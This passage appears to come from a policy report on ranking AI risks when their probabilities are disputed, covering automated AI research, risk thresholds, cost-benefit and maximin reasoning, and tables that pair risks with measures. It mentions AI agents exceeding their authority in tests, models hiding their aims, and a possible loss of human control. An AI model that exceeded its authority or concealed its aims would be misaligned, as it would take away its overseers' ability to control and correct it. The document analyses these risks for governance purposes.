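| AI causes most of the acceleration | METR's judgement |
| Each generation speeds up the next one further | Inferred |
| Safety work and outside oversight fall behind | Inferred |
| Stronger models pursue aims that nobody intended | Inferred from agents that exceeded their authority in tests |
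| People can't regain control | Inferred |

The evidence is strongest at the start of the path. It takes little inference to see that faster AI research makes outside oversight harder, because an inspection or a new law still takes about as long as it did before. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are a small-scale example. Progress was twice as fast, so the company's models improved in that time by as much as they once did in 22 weeks.

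It is harder to say whether safety research inside the companies will fall behind. AI helps most with tasks whose answers a computer can check, and Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it has measured may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to verify. One of the hardest things to verify is whether a model is hiding its aims, so AI may speed up work on new abilities more than work on safety. A planned check of how Anthropic divides computing power between these two kinds of work could have provided direct evidence, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped it before METR reached a conclusion.

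The remaining steps depend on what stronger models would try to do. Faster research doesn't make a model misaligned, but it gives developers less time to notice if it is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. The measured acceleration is therefore good evidence that people will have less time to prepare, but much weaker evidence that they will lose control.

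### Reporting and reviewing internal progress

The public learns about research inside AI companies mostly from what the companies choose to publish, and the wording can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report from August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it considered it plausible that the factor exceeded 2, and METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed how close the company was to the limit of 2.

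A reporting law could require each frontier developer to send a government agency the same few figures every quarter: its agents' success on a fixed set of research tasks, the rate at which its best internal models are improving, and the share of its computing power used for safety. The companies already collect much of this, so the cost would be modest. As with incident reports, the agency could keep the details confidential, which would answer Anthropic's objection about helping competitors. Leaks are a real risk because the figures would be valuable to rivals and foreign governments.

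Figures alone are not enough, because a company chooses how to interpret them. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the risk. Outside reviewers can find such flaws, but METR needed an invitation to work at Anthropic, as it did at OpenAI. A law could give reviewers a right to the evidence and let them send the unredacted version to the agency.

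Reporting and review could both supply the evidence for an if-then commitment, though neither would slow research down. Reviewers would have to work continuously. If research became five times faster, the field would make more than a year's progress, at the old pace, during an eleven-week review, and the models reviewed would be out of date by the end.

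## How to rank risks when their probabilities are disputed

Reviews of AI research, screening of DNA orders and security updates for hospitals compete for money and officials' time. A government can rank these measures without settling how likely the disaster is that each is meant to prevent, but the ranking depends on the rule it uses.

### Eight criteria

Five criteria describe the risk itself:

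- **Severity:** how much harm people would suffer if it happened.
- **Likelihood:** the chance that it happens within a stated period.
- **Reversibility:** whether people could repair the harm afterwards.
- **Marginal risk:** how much AI adds to what people could already do.
- **Strength of evidence:** how far measurements, as opposed to opinions, support the other ratings.

Another three describe a measure against the risk:

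- **Effectiveness:** the share of the risk that the measure would remove.
- **Cost:** the money it takes and the useful activity it prevents.
- **Preparation time:** how long people need before the measure works.

Frontier AI companies rarely estimate severity and likelihood directly. They mostly rely on capability thresholds instead, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out. A model that can break into well-defended systems crosses such a threshold no matter how many people would misuse it. Companies also measure marginal risk against different baselines, so a claim about marginal risk means little unless the company names its baseline.

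*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to handle weak measurements. An evaluator can compare a limit with the best estimate or with the upper end of the range that the data allow. If the limit were a doubling of a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task, the two methods would give different answers for the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 novices, where the best estimate was a factor of 1.4 but the range went up to 2.6. The paper would treat a range that includes the limit as a reason to run a larger study. It also recommends a margin of safety, such as a limit halfway to an expert's ability, especially for open-weight models. Because research on these risks is scarce, it recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds.

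### What other industries tolerate

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). If a risk is unacceptable, HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to carry on. If a risk is broadly acceptable, HSE usually requires no further reduction. People tolerate risks between these two regions for the sake of the benefits, provided the operator keeps the risks as low as reasonably practicable.

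Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) considers an individual's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 a year for the public. It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable. It also regards the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The 1 in 5,000 figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from a cluster of industrial sites just tolerable after improvements. So it reflects a political decision about one place, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

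Saeri and colleagues claim that many frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and they cite two American guidelines on dam safety as support. One of them, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), uses a dam's annual probability of failure and the expected number of deaths per year.

A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year, or 1 in 48. That is roughly 100 times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people. The Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe starts at a million deaths. If the experts had deaths in mind and their estimate is right, the risk is far higher than HSE would tolerate from a chemical plant.

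HSE's limits for individuals lead to a different result. A 2.1% annual chance of a million deaths means an average of 21,000 deaths a year. Among 8 billion people, that is a risk of about 1 in 400,000 each, well inside the tolerable region. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability that it happens. A 0.1% chance of extinction within ten years, as in the earlier example about superintelligence, gives each person a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is HSE's limit for the public. The critic's guess of 1 in 10 million over ten years implies a risk of 1 in 100 million a year, which HSE would regard as broadly acceptable.

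The Delphi panel's definition of catastrophe also included financial losses, with a threshold of $100 billion, but HSE's limits cover only deaths. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million for cost-benefit purposes. At that rate, a million deaths would be valued at more than ten times the study's financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, so the claim about intolerable risk is much better supported for deaths than for financial losses.

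*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that governments never set safety goals of this kind for AI, which let the technology's promoters substitute arms-race logic for them. With a public limit, each company would have to explain why it believes its models stay below it. The limit wouldn't settle how likely a disaster is or which measure a government should adopt. Saeri and colleagues did not assess what any measure would cost or how well it would work.

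### When a measure pays for itself

On average, a measure is worth its cost when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *r* the share of the risk that the measure removes, *L* the loss if the harm happens, and *C* the cost of the measure.

Suppose a wave of cyberattacks would cost $100 billion, and a $2 billion programme to install security updates in hospitals and power companies would remove 25% of the risk. The programme breaks even when *p* is 2/(0.25 × 100), or 8%. If a $5 million register of AI incidents would remove 10% of the risk by helping companies avoid one another's failures, it breaks even at 0.05%.

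Experts whose estimates range from 0.1% to 20% will disagree about the updates but can agree on the register. Even the most sceptical expects the register to prevent $10 million in losses at a cost of $5 million. Their dispute affects the decision only when a measure's break-even probability lies between their estimates.

Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the dispute about the updates, because the decision then depends on the method of averaging. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 20% is about 10%, which would justify the programme, but the geometric mean, which gives equal weight to equal ratios, is about 1.4%, which is too low to justify it.

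A robust measure is one that helps, or at least does no harm, under each of the competing views. It can cost money, but its break-even probability must be below the lowest estimate anyone seriously defends. The register meets that standard for these experts, though someone who put the chance of the attacks at one in ten million would pay only $1,000 for it.

The register's cost and effect are uncertain too. In robust decision-making, analysts test a measure against many combinations of assumptions instead of looking for the best choice under a single set. If the register cost $50 million and removed only 5% of the risk, its break-even probability would rise to 1%, and the expert who estimates 0.1% would be right to object. A trial that showed how much incident reports reduce risk could therefore be more useful than another survey of experts.

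HSE tilts the calculation towards safety. An operator in the tolerable region has to adopt a reasonable measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of major chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, mentions a suggested maximum cost-to-benefit ratio of ten to one. At that ratio, the security updates would break even at 0.8% instead of 8%.

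Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) also proposes giving worst-case outcomes more weight in cost-benefit analysis. It adds that regulators should build a portfolio of measures that don't all fail for the same reason. If two safeguards each miss 30% of attacks, independently of each other, only 9% get past both, but if they rely on the same AI model and have the same blind spots, 30% do.

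### Deciding without a probability

Unlike expected loss, maximin and minimax regret do not require probabilities. Under maximin, a government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, it chooses the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 if nobody acts, and a measure that costs 10 would reduce that loss to 60.

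| Choice | Total loss if the danger is real | Total loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Act | 70 | 10 |

The expected loss is 100*p* without the measure and 60*p* + 10 with it, so a government that minimises expected loss acts only if *p* is above 25%. A government that uses maximin acts because its worst possible loss is 70 with the measure and 100 without it. A government that uses minimax regret also acts, because it would lose 30 more than it had to if it did nothing and the catastrophe happened, but only 10 more if it acted needlessly. Under both of these rules, the government would still act if *p* fell from 20% to one in a billion, as long as it still treated the catastrophe as possible.

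If the measure's cost rises to 25, maximin and minimax regret give different answers. The worst possible loss is 85 with the measure and 100 without it, so acting is still the better choice under maximin. But the largest possible regret is 25 for acting, if the measure turns out to be unnecessary, and only 15 for doing nothing, so doing nothing is the better choice under minimax regret.

In a choice like this one, maximin always gives the same answer as expected loss with *p* set to 100%, and minimax regret gives the same answer as with *p* set to 50%. A government that adopts either rule because it distrusts probabilities is therefore acting as if it had chosen a high probability.

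HSE notes that absolute limits on risk often lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases at disproportionate cost, and that pure cost-benefit analysis sets no upper limit on the risk people may have to bear. It therefore uses a fixed limit for the highest risks and weighs costs against benefits below that limit.

### Limits on precaution

Maximin is weak because anyone can change its answer by imagining something worse. If somebody claims that an agent that books hospital appointments might bring down civilisation, in some way nobody can describe, maximin would forbid the agent. If somebody else then claims that the same agent might lead to a discovery that stops a deadly pandemic, maximin would require using it.

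Calling a loss infinite makes risks even harder to rank. Any chance of an infinite loss gives an infinite expected loss, so a one-in-two chance ranks no higher than a one-in-a-trillion chance.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the precautionary principle to AI through human rights law. It argues that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI, and that AI's benefits do not justify waiting. The argument works well for regulation with few drawbacks. If a measure would delay medical treatments, a state would also have to consider the people who would die because of the delay, since the right to life presumably protects them too.

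The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a similar difficulty in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including regulation, because every option carries some risk. Sunstein supported a narrower version for possible catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Even then, he wanted regulators to consider what a precaution costs and whether it creates new dangers.

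The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), accepts maximin only under four conditions, most of which he takes from John Rawls:

1. Decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
2. They care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Screening DNA orders fits these conditions fairly well, since honest laboratories lose little more than time. A worldwide ban on advanced AI does not easily meet the condition about gains, because many people care a great deal about the medicine and science a ban might delay. A risk that passes the test for concreteness is also much easier to defend as realistic than one with no known pathway.

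Some dangers may seem unrealistic only because nobody has thought of them yet. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) offers a way to include them without letting them dominate the decision, by giving a limited weight to a "residual" state that stands for whatever is missing from the list of possible outcomes. Suppose a new technology beats the safe option by 2 units across all the listed outcomes, and the residual state has a weight of 5%. Under the paper's version of expected welfare, the safe option is preferable if it would do more than 40 units better in the residual state, because 5% of 40 is 2. Both the 5% and the 40 are judgements, but others can challenge them. The case for precaution disappears if most surprises are likely to be pleasant.

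### What a year's delay is worth

Acting now can be better than never acting but worse than waiting. Suppose a measure costs 1 and would prevent a loss of 40 if the danger is real, and the chance of that is 5%. On average, the measure prevents a loss of 2, which is more than it costs, so it is better than never acting.

Now suppose that a year of research would reveal whether the danger is real. A government that waits can drop the measure if the danger turns out to be imaginary, which saves *C*(1 − *p*) on average. But the harm might happen during that year. If *q* is the chance of that and *D* is the loss that the measure would have prevented, the government should act now when

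*C*(1 − *p*) < *q* × *D*.

With these numbers, *q* has to be above 0.95/40, or about 2.4%. The harm can happen only if the danger is real, so *q* can't be more than 5%. Acting immediately therefore makes sense only for someone who thinks a real danger would have nearly an even chance of causing the harm within the year.

This case for waiting assumes that a year of research will settle the question. If the research has only a one-in-five chance of doing so, and the government would adopt the measure if it didn't, waiting saves a fifth as much, and the threshold for acting now falls to about 0.5%. HSE warns of "paralysis by analysis", where people use the need for more information as an excuse to put off a decision. Each year of waiting can look reasonable even if the research never settles anything.

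The calculation also assumes that the measure works as soon as the government adopts it. If the measure takes two years to build, a government that starts in December 2026 is protected by the end of 2028, and one that starts a year later is protected by the end of 2029. In that case, *q* should be the chance of harm during 2029, when AI systems will probably be much more capable than they are now.

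Waiting can also make a measure cheaper. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026), a research organisation, describes an "automatability trigger", under which a law takes effect only when AI can do the compliance work cheaply. In one example, a law against exporting dangerous models would apply once a tool could identify them with error rates of at most 1% and for at most $10,000 per model. This could appeal to people who want regulation eventually but worry about its cost today. But LawAI acknowledges that an administration opposed to regulation could delay the official finding that the tool exists. The law would also not protect against dangers that appeared before the tool did.

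### Radical optionality

A government can use a period of waiting to prepare. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid overregulating AI in the short term while quickly building the capacity to regulate it well. Both work at LawAI. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, at least as much as the industrial revolution did.
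2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage their risks and benefits.
3. A technology with such important military uses will need some government oversight.
4. Building the necessary institutions will take years.

Preparation affects the decision to wait in two ways. It provides better information, which makes a year's wait more likely to settle the question, and it puts trained staff and legal powers in place, so a measure starts working sooner. Winter and Bullock therefore recommend compulsory reports to government, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models and if-then rules. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

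Winter and Bullock also want rules that an agency can update. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind one of the best reasoning models of the time. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than a legislature. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that this gives more power to unelected officials, and they would limit that power through narrow mandates and political oversight.

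Their argument about spending is less convincing. They want governments to spend almost unlimited money on preparation because, they say, even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost "a thousand times over". Whether it would depends on the size of the benefit. Suppose a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion has a 10% chance of happening, and a $1 billion programme has a 5% chance of removing 1% of that risk. The expected saving is only $5 million. If the catastrophe would instead cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, the expected saving is $5 billion and the programme is worth its cost.

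Winter and Bullock criticise people who let an "infinite" harm decide the matter, but their own case for nearly unlimited spending comes close to the same mistake. Their case for inexpensive measures doesn't depend on such high stakes, and it became stronger in 2026. In August, after the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said that voluntary reports had proved insufficient. Arnold called for compulsory incident reporting, powers to investigate, and more insight into how companies use AI internally, all in place before the next major incident.

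### Six risks and six measures

The ratings below are judgements. They are deliberately coarse, because the evidence doesn't support finer ones.

| Risk | Severity at worst | Likelihood within five years | Reversible? | AI's marginal contribution | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exceeding their authority | Extreme, if people lose control | Small cases already occur; loss of control is disputed | Small cases mostly; loss of control perhaps not | Nearly all of the risk | Strong for small cases, weak for loss of control |
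| Ordinary agent errors | Moderate | Already occur | Mostly | Moderate | Strong that they occur, weak on how often |
| AI-run cyberattacks | High | Already occur; very large ones are disputed | Mostly | Moderate, probably larger for unskilled attackers | Moderate |
| Autonomous weapons | High | Already in use | No | Unclear | Moderate |
| Biological weapons | Extreme | Low, but disputed | No | Small in the 2025 laboratory trial, probably growing | Moderate on AI's help to novices; no known attacks |
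| Automated AI research | Extreme, through other risks | Acceleration is under way; catastrophe is disputed | Unclear | Nearly all of the risk | Strong for acceleration, weak for catastrophe |

The next table pairs each risk with one measure and ranks the measures in three ways. These ranks are judgements too, with 1 as the highest priority. The "sceptic" and "worried" columns rank measures by how much expected harm they prevent for their cost. The sceptic puts the chance of each extreme outcome far below 1%, while the worried person puts it at several per cent. The "worst case" column ranks measures by how much of the worst realistic harm they would prevent, which matters most under maximin and minimax regret when measures are cheap.

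| Measure and risk | Effectiveness | Cost | Preparation time | Sceptic | Worried | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory incident reports, including internal tests (agents exceeding their authority) | Indirect | Low | Months | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| A delay before permanent deletion of data (agent errors) | High for lost data | Low | Months | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Security updates for hospitals, schools and power companies (cyberattacks) | Moderate | High | Years | 2 | 4 | 4 |
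| National limits on the area and duration of each attack (autonomous weapons) | Moderate | Disputed military cost | Months to years | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Compulsory screening of DNA orders (biological weapons) | Moderate | Low | Months to years | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Quarterly figures and outside review (automated AI research) | Indirect | Low | Months | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The delay before deletion changes rank the most. The sceptic ranks it first because it would prevent a frequent harm with very little effort, but it comes last in a worst-case ranking because lost data is rarely a catastrophe. Incident reports and research figures rank higher in the worst case than they do for the sceptic. They matter most to people who take loss of control seriously, although neither would prevent it unless somebody acted on the information.

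DNA screening stays in the top three throughout because it also works against people who don't use AI. Security updates also stop human attackers, so they never drop below fourth. They would probably move up if a government gave more weight to preparation time, because a hospital can't install years of missing updates in the week after an attack.

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, can rank limits on autonomous weapons differently depending on whose worst case counts. For a family living near a petrol station, the worst case is a drone that picks the wrong target. A government at war may think defeat is worse, in which case maximin could count against the limits.

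Replacing one measure with another can change the ranking as much as changing the decision rule. Suppose automated AI research could lead to a loss of $10 trillion, and a government considers halting the research instead of collecting figures. If the halt cost $1 trillion and removed half the risk, it would break even at a 20% probability that the danger is real, and both maximin and minimax regret would favour it. If it cost $3 trillion, it would break even at 60%. Maximin would still favour the halt, but minimax regret would not, because a needless halt would waste $3 trillion, while not halting would cost $2 trillion more than halting if the danger were real.
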